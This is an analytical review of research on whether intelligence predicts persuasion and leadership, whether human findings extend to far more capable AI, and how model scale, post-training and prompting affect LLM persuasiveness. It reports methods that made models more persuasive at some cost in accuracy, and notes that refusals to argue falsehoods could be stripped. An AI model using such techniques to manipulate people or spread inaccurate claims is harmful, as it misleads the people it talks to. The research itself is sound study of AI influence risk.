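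In *When Intelligence Is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*, Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008) found that the effect of intelligence on sales depended on social competence. Salespeople high in both sold the most, while those with high intelligence but low social competence sold the least, even less than those low in both.

When the effect of intelligence on sales depends on social skills, the average effect can be close to zero. In a hypothetical example, one standard deviation more intelligence raises sales by 0.30 standard deviations among people with good social skills and lowers them by 0.22 among people with poor ones. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 0.04, although intelligence matters a fair amount in both. Nobody knows whether this explains the result in the earlier meta-analysis, and interactions between two traits often fail to replicate.

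The more surprising half of the result is that intelligence harms less socially skilled salespeople. Intelligent salespeople with poor social skills may explain too much or correct customers who are wrong, much as Simonton thought very intelligent leaders talk above their followers. Less intelligent salespeople with the same poor social skills would have fewer opportunities to do either.

A later meta-analysis is more favourable to intelligence. Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal (2010), in *Drivers of Sales Performance*, reviewed research from 1982 to 2008 and found that cognitive aptitude, which covers general, verbal and quantitative ability, was one of five kinds of predictor clearly linked to performance. When they analysed the predictors together, its weight was 0.23, a little below selling-related knowledge (0.28) and adaptiveness (0.27), or changing one's approach to suit the customer. These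 links varied in strength with how the studies measured performance, so the 0.23 does not contradict a figure of 0.04 for recorded sales alone.

### Which listeners are easiest to persuade

In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a message has to pass two stages to change someone's mind. The listener must take it in, which he called reception, and must then accept it, which he called yielding. The chance of influence is therefore

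P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding).

More intelligent listeners are better at following a message, so they are more likely to take it in (reception). They are also better at spotting its flaws and thinking of replies, so they are less likely to accept it (yielding). Which listeners are easiest to persuade therefore depends on how hard the message is to follow. The table uses invented numbers, with the chance of yielding set at 0.6 for a listener with an IQ of 85, 0.4 at 100 and 0.2 at 115 for every message.

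| Message | Chance of reception at IQ 85, 100, 115 | Chance of influence at IQ 85, 100, 115 |
|---|---|---|
| A simple slogan | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.20 |
| A moderately hard argument | 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.18, 0.28, 0.18 |
| A very hard argument | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.03, 0.08, 0.14 |

Slogans work best on the least intelligent listeners, moderately hard arguments on listeners of average intelligence, and very hard arguments on the most intelligent.

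Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's account in a 1992 meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, and found that less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent ones. People of moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. McGuire's account predicts the result for intelligence if most of the messages in the experiments were easy to follow, so that listeners differed mainly in how readily they yielded. The result does not show that less intelligent people would also be easier to persuade with a technical argument.

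A speaker can also make listeners more likely to yield by seeming competent. In experiments published in 1969, listeners argued back less against a competent speaker, and this explained their change of mind better than any difference in how much of the message they took in. A person who merely seems intelligent could therefore gain some of the advantage of being intelligent, as may happen when groups choose leaders who seem intelligent.

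*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled three experiments and found that persuaders succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with listeners who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition. After a correction for testing ten traits, this result narrowly missed statistical significance, though a similar result for changes in listeners' confidence reached it. People who knew more about physics or logic were no harder to persuade on those subjects, and those who knew more about probability were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade on that subject.

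### The gap between persuader and listener

If ability helps persuaders convince and listeners resist, the outcome may depend more on the gap in ability between them than on the persuader's own level. Shestowsky and her colleagues built a gap into their experiment by pairing students who differed in need for cognition. If both partners had been equally keen thinkers, neither would have had an advantage.

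If influence depends on the gap between the persuader's IQ and the listener's, studies that test only the persuader would understate how much intelligence matters. Suppose that persuaders meet listeners at random, and that influence correlates at 0.30 with the persuader's IQ minus the listener's. This gap varies more than either person's IQ because both IQs vary, so the correlation with the persuader's IQ alone is 0.30 divided by the square root of 2, or 0.21. A researcher who ignored the listeners would conclude that intelligence explained about 4.5 per cent of the variance in influence, when the gap explained 9 per cent.

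People mostly talk to friends, spouses and colleagues whose IQs are fairly close to their own, so the gaps are smaller than they would be between random pairs. Even among random pairs, only about 1 in 200 differs by more than 60 points. Researchers have therefore seen very few conversations between people with a large IQ gap.

A larger gap in intelligence can also work against the persuader. In McGuire's account, a much more intelligent speaker will more often have an argument that the listener cannot answer, which raises yielding, but may put it in a way that the listener cannot follow, which lowers reception. The outcome depends largely on whether the speaker can simplify, as with Simonton's leaders. Judging what a listener understands resembles the adaptiveness that helps salespeople, and it probably correlates only weakly with general cognitive ability, as most measures of the ability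 to read people do.

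## Whether human correlations can be extended to much greater intelligence

Researchers know very little about how people interact when their IQs are very far apart, and the gap between people and a machine far more intelligent than any person would be wider still. Sceptics who infer from human correlations that such a machine would gain little influence are extending those correlations well beyond the people researchers studied.

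### What a correlation of 0.27 predicts

The corrected correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership means that leadership is, on average, 0.27 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of IQ. At that rate, people with an IQ of 160, which is four standard deviations above the mean, would average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in leadership, ahead of 86 per cent of people. Individuals vary widely around that average, and about 13 per cent of people with an IQ of 160 would still be below-average leaders.

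The slope and scatter of the human data don't imply an upper limit on leadership. If the linear trend continued, a being 15 standard deviations above the human mean in intelligence would be about 4 standard deviations above the human mean in leadership, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches.

The size of a correlation also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. If a population's intelligence varied ten times as widely as ours, with the same slope and the same scatter from other causes, the range restriction formula given earlier would raise the correlation from 0.27 to 0.94. Intelligence could therefore explain little of the variation among humans but most of it over a wider range, if the relationship stayed linear.

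Human data can hardly show whether the correlation extends to much greater intelligence. The table compares three hypothetical curves, each with an overall correlation of 0.27 between IQ and leadership. In the first, leadership rises steadily with IQ. In the second, it stops rising at an IQ of 130, roughly where Chollet saw the advantage level off. In the third, it rises twice as fast above 130. The entries show the average leadership of people at each IQ level, in standard deviations above the mean.

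| Intelligence | Steady rise | Flat above 130 | Twice as steep above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 115 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| IQ 130 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| IQ 160 | 1.08 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| 10 standard deviations above the mean | 2.70 | 0.55 | 4.75 |
| Variance explained among humans | 7.29% | 7.33% | 7.33% |

The curves almost coincide up to an IQ of 130, and only about 2 per cent of people score higher than that. Even with perfectly reliable measures, a researcher would need to test about 18,000 people in the same way to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the flat curve from the straight line. *Intelligence and leadership* covered more than twice as many people, but it combined a single correlation from each sample, and those correlations can't show whether the relationship curves. At ten standard deviations above the mean, the flat curve predicts a fairly good leader, while the steep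 one predicts a leader whom only about one person in a million could match.

Sceptics can argue that the relation between intelligence and influence must flatten eventually, since nobody can have more influence than complete control. But it could flatten just above the level of the cleverest humans or very far above it.

Another problem with the row for ten standard deviations is that IQ only ranks people, so someone has to decide how many standard deviations above the mean to place a machine. Suppose a machine solves problems 1,000 times as fast as the average person. If people's speed doubles with each standard deviation of IQ, the machine is about 10 standard deviations up, and the straight line puts it 2.7 above the mean in leadership. If speed rises by only a tenth with each standard deviation, the machine is about 72 up, and the same line puts it nearly 20 above the mean. Researchers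 could time people to find the right conversion, but it would differ for each kind of problem.

The sceptics have a better argument, which is that the slope is small when measured in points of persuasion. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the standard deviation among persuaders in the same group was only about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. If IQ correlated with persuasive skill at 0.3, a straight line would predict that someone ten standard deviations above average in IQ would move listeners only about 2 points more than the 4.7 that unprepared members of the public achieved. Elite debaters, however, moved listeners by 8.3 points, more than the line predicts even at ten standard deviations. They had practice and preparation, which IQ does not measure, so the line for IQ cannot be an upper limit on persuasion.

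### Chess

Chess is a useful test of the sceptics' reasoning because machines already play it far better than people. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 people in total and found an average raw correlation of 0.24. The correlation was nearly the same for abstract reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. The raw correlation for leadership is lower, at 0.17. Chess ratings and intelligence tests are both quite reliable, so correcting for random error would not change the 0.24 much.

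A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent on the Elo scale scores about 76 per cent of the points in their games. The rated players in these studies averaged 2,018. If one standard deviation is 200 rating points, as Burgoyne and colleagues assume, a correlation of 0.24 means that 15 more IQ points go with about 48 more rating points. The best programs rate above 3,500 on the lists that computer-chess enthusiasts keep, while the human record is 2,882, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. If the relationship between IQ and rating held at higher ratings, a person would need about 460 IQ points more than the average rated player in these studies to reach 3,500.

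Chess programs have nothing like an IQ of that size, and most can only play chess. They became strong by examining enormous numbers of positions and learning to judge them well. Chess is therefore good evidence that a weak correlation between intelligence and chess skill among people does not limit how skilled a machine can become, but it gives little reason to think that general intelligence would produce that skill.

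In human chess, too, the link between intelligence and skill seems to weaken at higher levels of play. The correlation between abstract reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones, and 0.32 in young players but 0.11 in adults. In groups with an average rating of 2,000 or more, it was -0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson argued that practice gradually builds specialised skills that replace the general ability beginners rely on.

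Burgoyne and colleagues advise caution about the pattern. The ranked players differed less in strength than players in general, which lowers the correlation. All the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. In studies that used full IQ tests, the average correlation was 0.10, largely because of one group of elite players with a correlation of -0.51. Without that group, the average was again 0.24.

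Even if the plateau is real and extra intelligence does nothing for strong human players, programs still overtook them. If leaders gained nothing from an IQ above 130, that would be an equally poor guide to what a machine could do.

### Why influence may be unlike chess

Sceptics such as Narayanan reply that most tasks are not like chess. In slides on AI and work, he argues that people are limited at chess by how much they can compute, while writing has limits in the task itself and progress in medical research depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

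Persuasion differs from chess in the feedback available for practice. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of training, because it could play against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took twenty years to develop, and its engineers had to test each stage on real roads. Chess has fixed rules, so a program that plays itself is playing real chess. A system that practises on simulated listeners learns what persuades the simulations, and people may react differently.

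Influence over people falls between those two examples. In the persuasion experiments, a conversation took about 14 minutes and researchers then measured any change of opinion, so a company with many users could collect thousands of results in a day. A political career takes decades to produce one result. Slow feedback is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a machine could learn to win lasting power the way AlphaZero learned chess, but a weak reason to doubt that it could learn to persuade people in short conversations.

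A chess player also has to answer every move or lose, whereas a listener can leave. This limits what any persuader can do with one unwilling person, as with Cegłowski's cat. Being able to leave protects a large population less well. If 999 people in 1,000 reject a proposal, someone who puts it to a million people will still find 1,000 who accept, which is how email fraud works. This advantage comes from the number of attempts, not from intelligence, but a machine would have it too.

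*AI is not normal technology* uses the history of chess to suggest how Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is no more intelligent than people who use it may become outdated. For some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, so the claim would have been reasonable about chess. Human help now adds little or nothing to the best programs. Whether the same will happen in persuasion, negotiation or politics depends on how much better than the best humans it is possible to be, which the comparison with chess cannot establish.

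A small gap between the best people and ordinary ones is weak evidence that an ability has a low ceiling. Most adults can repeat between five and nine digits after hearing them once, while a cheap phone stores billions. Sceptics could still use the gap to estimate how much room persuasion has to improve beyond human level. Elite debaters moved listeners by less than twice as much as members of the public did, whereas the best chess players almost never lose to an average club player. Persuasion may therefore have a lower ceiling than chess, or depend more on the listener.

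### Weak correlations at work

Correlations as low as the one for leadership are common for many human skills. For years psychologists quoted Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 figure of 0.51 for the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes flaws in how earlier reviews had corrected for range restriction. Paul Sackett and his co-authors found these flaws in 2022 and estimated the correlation at 0.31 from the same twentieth-century research.

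Newer data gave an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a raw correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. The true correlation also seems to vary between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so it could be near zero in some jobs and above 0.4 in others.

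| Outcome | r with cognitive ability | Chance that the higher on one is also higher on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 67% |
| Job performance, 2022 revision | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job performance, data from this century | 0.22 | 57% |
| Chess skill, uncorrected | 0.24 | 58% |
| Leadership | 0.27 | 59% |

If a correlation of 0.27 suggests that intelligence adds little to influence, then a correlation of 0.22 suggests that it adds little to job performance. Yet few people would expect a far more capable mind to be hardly any better at jobs such as engineering, medicine or accountancy. Someone could accept that conclusion, but their claim would then no longer be specific to influence.

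A better reply is that job performance is itself partly social, since supervisors rated it in most of these studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) gives this some support. The raw correlation between ability and performance was 0.33 for objective measures, such as test scores or sales, and 0.17 for ratings. Many of the objective measures came from laboratory tasks, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for the setting.

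The pattern is reversed for selling, where more intelligent salespeople got better ratings but hardly sold more. This is the best evidence in these data that influencing people differs from other work, although it comes from one older review. The results of leaders' groups follow the more usual pattern, in which intelligence correlates more strongly with objective measures than with ratings.

### Traits that a machine might also have

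Several traits predict influence at least as well as IQ does. Extraverts are slightly more likely to lead, ambitious salespeople sell more, and people who talk a lot tend to end up in charge. These findings, which sceptics cite to show that intelligence counts for little, are less reassuring about a machine that could also have those traits.

An AI system does not get tired or embarrassed, and it can write to the same customer for the fiftieth time as politely as the first. Developers can train it to be warm and forthcoming. In the bargaining experiment, students who aimed for a better price tended to get one, and developers can easily give a program a high target. In humans, the five personality traits together correlate with leadership at 0.48. If these traits are unrelated to intelligence, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence alone would on average lead better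 than 71 per cent of people. Someone who was also two standard deviations above average on the combined personality traits would on average lead better than 93 per cent.

Persistence requires a goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writes that many people expect advanced systems to pursue goals because goal-directed behaviour is valuable to the companies that build them and because training may produce it unintentionally. She then lists weaknesses in the argument that includes this reasoning. A system with no goals of its own could still be persistent on behalf of its user.

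A machine with these traits might not get the same benefit from them. A person who talks a lot in a meeting uses up the others' speaking time, and everyone can see who is speaking, whereas a group may just find a talkative program annoying and can switch it off.

Sceptics also argue that a machine may lack what matters most, such as trust, status, a body and money. Patel's case depends on this, since reasoning skill alone doesn't make anyone the lawful head of a government. Physical traits also matter to some degree, since taller Swedes were more likely to run a large company.

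Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. An owner can give a system money, or it can earn some. Trust is harder to predict because all copies of a system share one reputation. If it serves a million people well, the next person has reason to trust it, and no human adviser can build a reputation on that scale. If one copy deceives someone, people can hold it against every copy, whereas a human swindler can move to another town. Status may be the hardest to get, but a system could advise people who already have it. The missing advantages are a strong argument that a machine could not hold high office, but a weaker argument that it could not influence people who do.

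### Whether traits add or multiply

Judge, Colbert and Ilies offered another reason a trait could matter a great deal and still correlate weakly with leadership. A leader may need several traits together, such as the intelligence to make good decisions, the dominance to convince others and the drive to persist. If so, the effects of these traits multiply, and someone who lacks one gains little from the others.

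Suppose that a leader needs four unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and that half of all people have each trait. One person in 16 has all four and becomes a leader. Nobody can lead without all four, yet intelligence, like each of the others, correlates with being a leader at only 0.26. A machine with all four traits would do far better than that correlation suggests.

The same idea has a long history in research on work, where many textbooks say that performance is ability multiplied by motivation. Van Iddekinge and colleagues tested it by asking other researchers for their original data, because no published study reported everything they needed. The main test used 40 samples with a total of 8,507 people. They first predicted performance from the sum of ability and motivation, then added the product of the two to the prediction.

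Adding the product of ability and motivation barely improved prediction, raising the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.56 to 0.58 after corrections. Ability accounted for 60 per cent of the variance that the full model explained, motivation for 31 and their product for 9. The slope between ability and performance was 0.22 for people one standard deviation below average in motivation, 0.24 at the average and 0.25 for people one standard deviation above, whereas if ability and motivation multiplied, ability should make little difference to people who barely try. In 67 separate analyses, the slope rose noticeably with motivation in 23, fell noticeably in 17 and barely changed in 27.

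This counts against the general idea that traits multiply, but it does not directly test what Judge and his colleagues suggested. The studies covered jobs, training and simulated work tasks, and they looked at motivation rather than dominance or charm. Employers also rarely keep people who make no effort, so the field studies contain few of the cases in which a missing trait would do the most damage. The product accounted for more in studies of real jobs (17 per cent) than in laboratories (2 per cent), the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

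Judge's suggestion requires an interaction like the one found among salespeople, whose intelligence helped only if they were socially competent. But that finding comes from a single study, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues found larger interactions in smaller samples, which suggests that a few unusual people can produce an interaction.

If the effects of different traits on persuasion mostly add, people who fear a powerful machine cannot argue that combining intelligence with charm and persistence would produce far more than the sum of the three. Sceptics also cannot argue that distrust would cancel a machine's other advantages, as it would if trustworthiness were close to zero and multiplied the other traits. A distrusted adviser would still gain something by reasoning better.

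The additive pattern may not hold far outside the human range either. The slopes above rise by about 0.015 for each standard deviation of motivation. For someone one standard deviation above average in both traits, the interaction adds only 0.015 standard deviations to performance, too little to notice. For a being ten standard deviations above average in both, it would add 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 from ability alone.

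### The case for setting the human correlations aside

These extrapolations required choosing a curve, a unit for machine intelligence, a list of traits that a machine would have, and a rule for combining them, and human data could not settle these choices. Different reasonable choices give anything from a fairly good leader to one beyond all human experience. This is the main argument that human correlations are the wrong evidence either way.

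The correlations between general cognitive ability and influence come from comparing people who have the same kind of brain and differ through genes, upbringing and luck. No study has raised someone's intelligence far above everyone else's and measured the effect on their influence. Human abilities are also correlated with one another, which is why an IQ score from one set of puzzles predicts anything about leading or selling. A chess program has a single ability at an extreme level, so a machine's skill at one task does not support a similar guess about its other abilities. Even if the relation in humans were known exactly, it might not apply to something whose abilities do not cluster in the human way.

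Critics can object that dismissing the human correlations discards the only evidence about how people respond to minds cleverer than their own. But that evidence does little to separate the two views. Patel's account implies a weak correlation between IQ and power, and so does Yudkowsky's, because he thinks that humans differ little from one another. Suppose someone finds the two views equally likely, and thinks a correlation this weak had an 80 per cent chance of turning up if the sceptics are right and a 60 per cent chance if they are wrong. Learning of it should raise that person's confidence in the sceptics only slightly, from 50 to 57 per cent.

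A second objection seems stronger, which is that studies of people also measure the listeners, and a machine would be dealing with the same listeners. People yield more readily to someone who seems competent, they fail to follow arguments that are too hard for them, and much of the persuasion wears off within months. None of these findings requires extrapolating to much greater intelligence, so doubts about extending the correlations with IQ are no reason to dismiss them.

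Studying AI systems directly has a similar problem, because researchers can test only the systems that exist. But AI systems already vary much more than people do in some abilities, and developers can change a system and test it again.

### Which forms of the sceptical inference survive

The comparison with chess shows that a low correlation between intelligence and influence among humans does not mean a far more intelligent being must have little influence. The human correlation does support a more modest claim about a system that resembles a person with an IQ of 145 and is otherwise ordinary, with one person's time and a stranger's reputation. The three curves in the first table give different estimates, placing its leadership above that of 71 to 85 per cent of people, but none gives any reason to expect it to dominate.

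Patel's version also holds up fairly well, because it concerns only skill with abstract concepts. Among people, that skill adds a modest amount to influence, and the amount seems to be about the same whatever their other traits. An AI system that improved only at coding and mathematics might gain little direct power over people. The argument would not apply to a system that also became better at reading and persuading people.

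Sceptics who believe in a ceiling on influence need to explain what causes it, because the cause determines whether it would apply to a machine. Chance decides some elections however well the candidates campaign, and a listener with a great deal to lose may refuse any speaker. These limits would apply to a machine too. But a machine might avoid Simonton's limit, which depends on leaders being unable to simplify, and Fiedler's, which depends on stress disrupting leaders' attention.

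For a similar reason, the fact that machines surpassed people at chess does not imply that they will do so at influence. IQ is also almost useless for predicting the toss of a fair coin, and no amount of additional intelligence would help with that.

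## Whether more capable AI systems are more persuasive

Researchers can compare large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to see whether more capable ones are more persuasive. This approximates making a person far more intelligent and measuring how much more persuasive they become, which researchers cannot do. Developers release language models in many sizes, and larger ones generally do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Size is only a rough measure of general capability, because developers also make models more capable by training them differently, but it varies by a factor of thousands.

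### Model size and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a message by a model, a message by a human researcher, or nothing, and then asked how much they agreed with the policy. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The true sizes of the two most advanced models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, are unknown, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

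A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The effect rose by 1.26 points each time the number of parameters grew by a factor of about 2.7 (one natural-log unit), so a tenfold increase adds about 2.9 points. On this curve, going from 10 to 100 billion parameters adds the same amount as going from 1 to 10 billion, which is why the researchers describe diminishing returns.

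The gains from size were smaller still among the largest models. The curve implies a gap of 4.7 points between models with 7 billion and 300 billion parameters, yet neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than the freely available Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion. A curve that levels off fitted the data somewhat better. Extended beyond the data, it implies an advantage over a 300-billion-parameter model of less than 1 point for a model with 3 trillion parameters and 1.25 points for one with 30 trillion. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

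Larger models may have been more persuasive mainly because small ones often failed at the basic task. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer clearly predicted persuasion. The largest models already had the maximum score.

The result is consistent with the sceptics' idea that greater ability adds little to persuasion, but a 200-word message gives a clever writer little room to show an advantage. The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the researchers had not trained any model to persuade. A model trained for it might exceed the ceiling of about 12 points that their data suggested.

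### Size, training and instructions in conversation

The next experiments used conversations and did include training for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

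This time the researchers measured scale by effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model on text before developers refine its behaviour. They also varied this refining stage, called post-training, and the instructions they gave the model. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 |
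| Ten times the compute, models with identical post-training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the compute, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 (could be chance) |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

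The last row compares two versions of the same model that differ in post-training. They differ in persuasiveness by more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers conclude that near-future gains in persuasion will come more from post-training and instructions than from scale.

General capability may still matter. Post-training also improves a model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions, so the newer GPT-4o may have been more capable in general as well as more persuasive. The cleanest evidence on scale comes from the models with identical post-training, whose persuasive effect rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That gain is small but reliable, and it shows no obvious levelling off, unlike the earlier results with single messages.

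To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training models to copy the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations worked less well, adding almost nothing to their persuasiveness.

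Using these predictions raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. It then persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose developers had used about 50 times as much compute. Its knowledge and reasoning had not improved, so a model can become much more persuasive without becoming generally more capable. This result fits well with Altman's expectation that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence.

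### Facts, and what they cost in accuracy

The researchers tried eight ways of instructing the models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing (putting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) did worse than the plain instruction, though both seem to need more insight into people.

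Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models with their developers' own post-training.

Fact-checking showed that 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not, but the most persuasive methods produced the least accurate claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger model, from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one.

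Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. But a company that trains a model only to change minds has no reason to correct the inaccuracy. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at first by 26.5 points. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

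### Benchmark scores and persuasion

Compute does not measure improvements from better training, so some researchers have compared models' persuasiveness with their scores on general tests, or benchmarks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment on nine controversial topics that found a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and their success in persuading people.

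Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models, from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in 2026. In most of the tests, another language model played the listener. The researchers measured general capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions, then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each persuasion test.

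Eight of the nine tests gave consistent results. Five of these tracked capability, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. These are far above the 0.27 correlation between intelligence and leadership in people, but part of the gap comes from the much wider range of ability among the models. Among the five most advanced models, the persuasion tests did not agree at all on which was more persuasive.

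The two tests that did not track capability required the model to deceive the listener. On one, which asked models to argue for a false claim, more capable models did worse (-0.57), mostly because they declined. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of defending it in 64 per cent of its answers. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, against a median of 63 per cent for all the models. It may have defended only the falsehoods that were easiest to believe, but its low overall score reflects refusals more than inability. Developers' training produces those refusals, and someone with control of a model might remove them.

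A simulated listener may not respond as a person would, so evidence from real people is stronger. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments about the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. On the immigration issue, talking to a model raised support by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

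Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their two experiments support this only weakly. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in both, although its developer reported that it had about doubled an earlier leading score on a very hard test of expert knowledge. Because Grok 4 was the only model in both experiments, it offers a rough way to compare them. On the minimum wage, its effect fell from 12.7 points in the first experiment to 10.7 in the second. The effects of the other three companies' models changed by -0.5 to 2.8 points from one version to the next, so they gained 1.5 to 4.8 points relative to Grok. The standard errors on these differences are about 2.5 points, so chance could explain each of them.

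They also found that supplying facts doesn't fully explain the models' persuasiveness. Instructing the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people moved, while suggesting something concrete for them to do had the strongest association. These associations may not be causal, because listeners who were already being persuaded may have invited such suggestions.

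### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best test of whether AI exceeds human ability is to compare it with people who persuade professionally or competitively. In *This House Debates AI*, a study of 100 debates, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 per cent against 20 experienced human debaters and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. Raters judged the arguments, so the result measures debating skill, not whether the arguments changed people's minds.

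Models released later did better on a harder test. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared leading models with debaters, canvassers and members of the public. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

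In the experiments with debaters, the models moved listeners by 13.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 4.7 for random members of the public. The models moved listeners 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9, for a debater after coaching. Among listeners who started out opposed, 48 per cent ended up in favour after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The models were more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues.

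To test behaviour, the researchers chose a charity the canvassers knew well, Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over a control group, about three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

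The donation result is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because the AI system was much better than trained humans at getting people to give money. It does not clearly refute the prediction, because giving away part of an unexpected pound to help children is hardly against anyone's interest. The experiment also compared the AI system with individual canvassers, whereas the prediction mentioned teams.

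Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions, a low-effort action, by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a model that is better at changing opinions is not necessarily better at getting people to act. Researchers measured the gains from scale on opinions, so it is risky to use those gains to predict what people will do.

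### Speed and volume

A leading model can write a long reply almost instantly, which no human can do. To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the models' replies were about as long as the debaters' and took about as long to arrive.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind AI at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
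| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 | |

When the models were slowed down, they lost their lead over the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners then rated their arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell almost twice as much as ratings of how well understood listeners felt or how much they enjoyed the conversation. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

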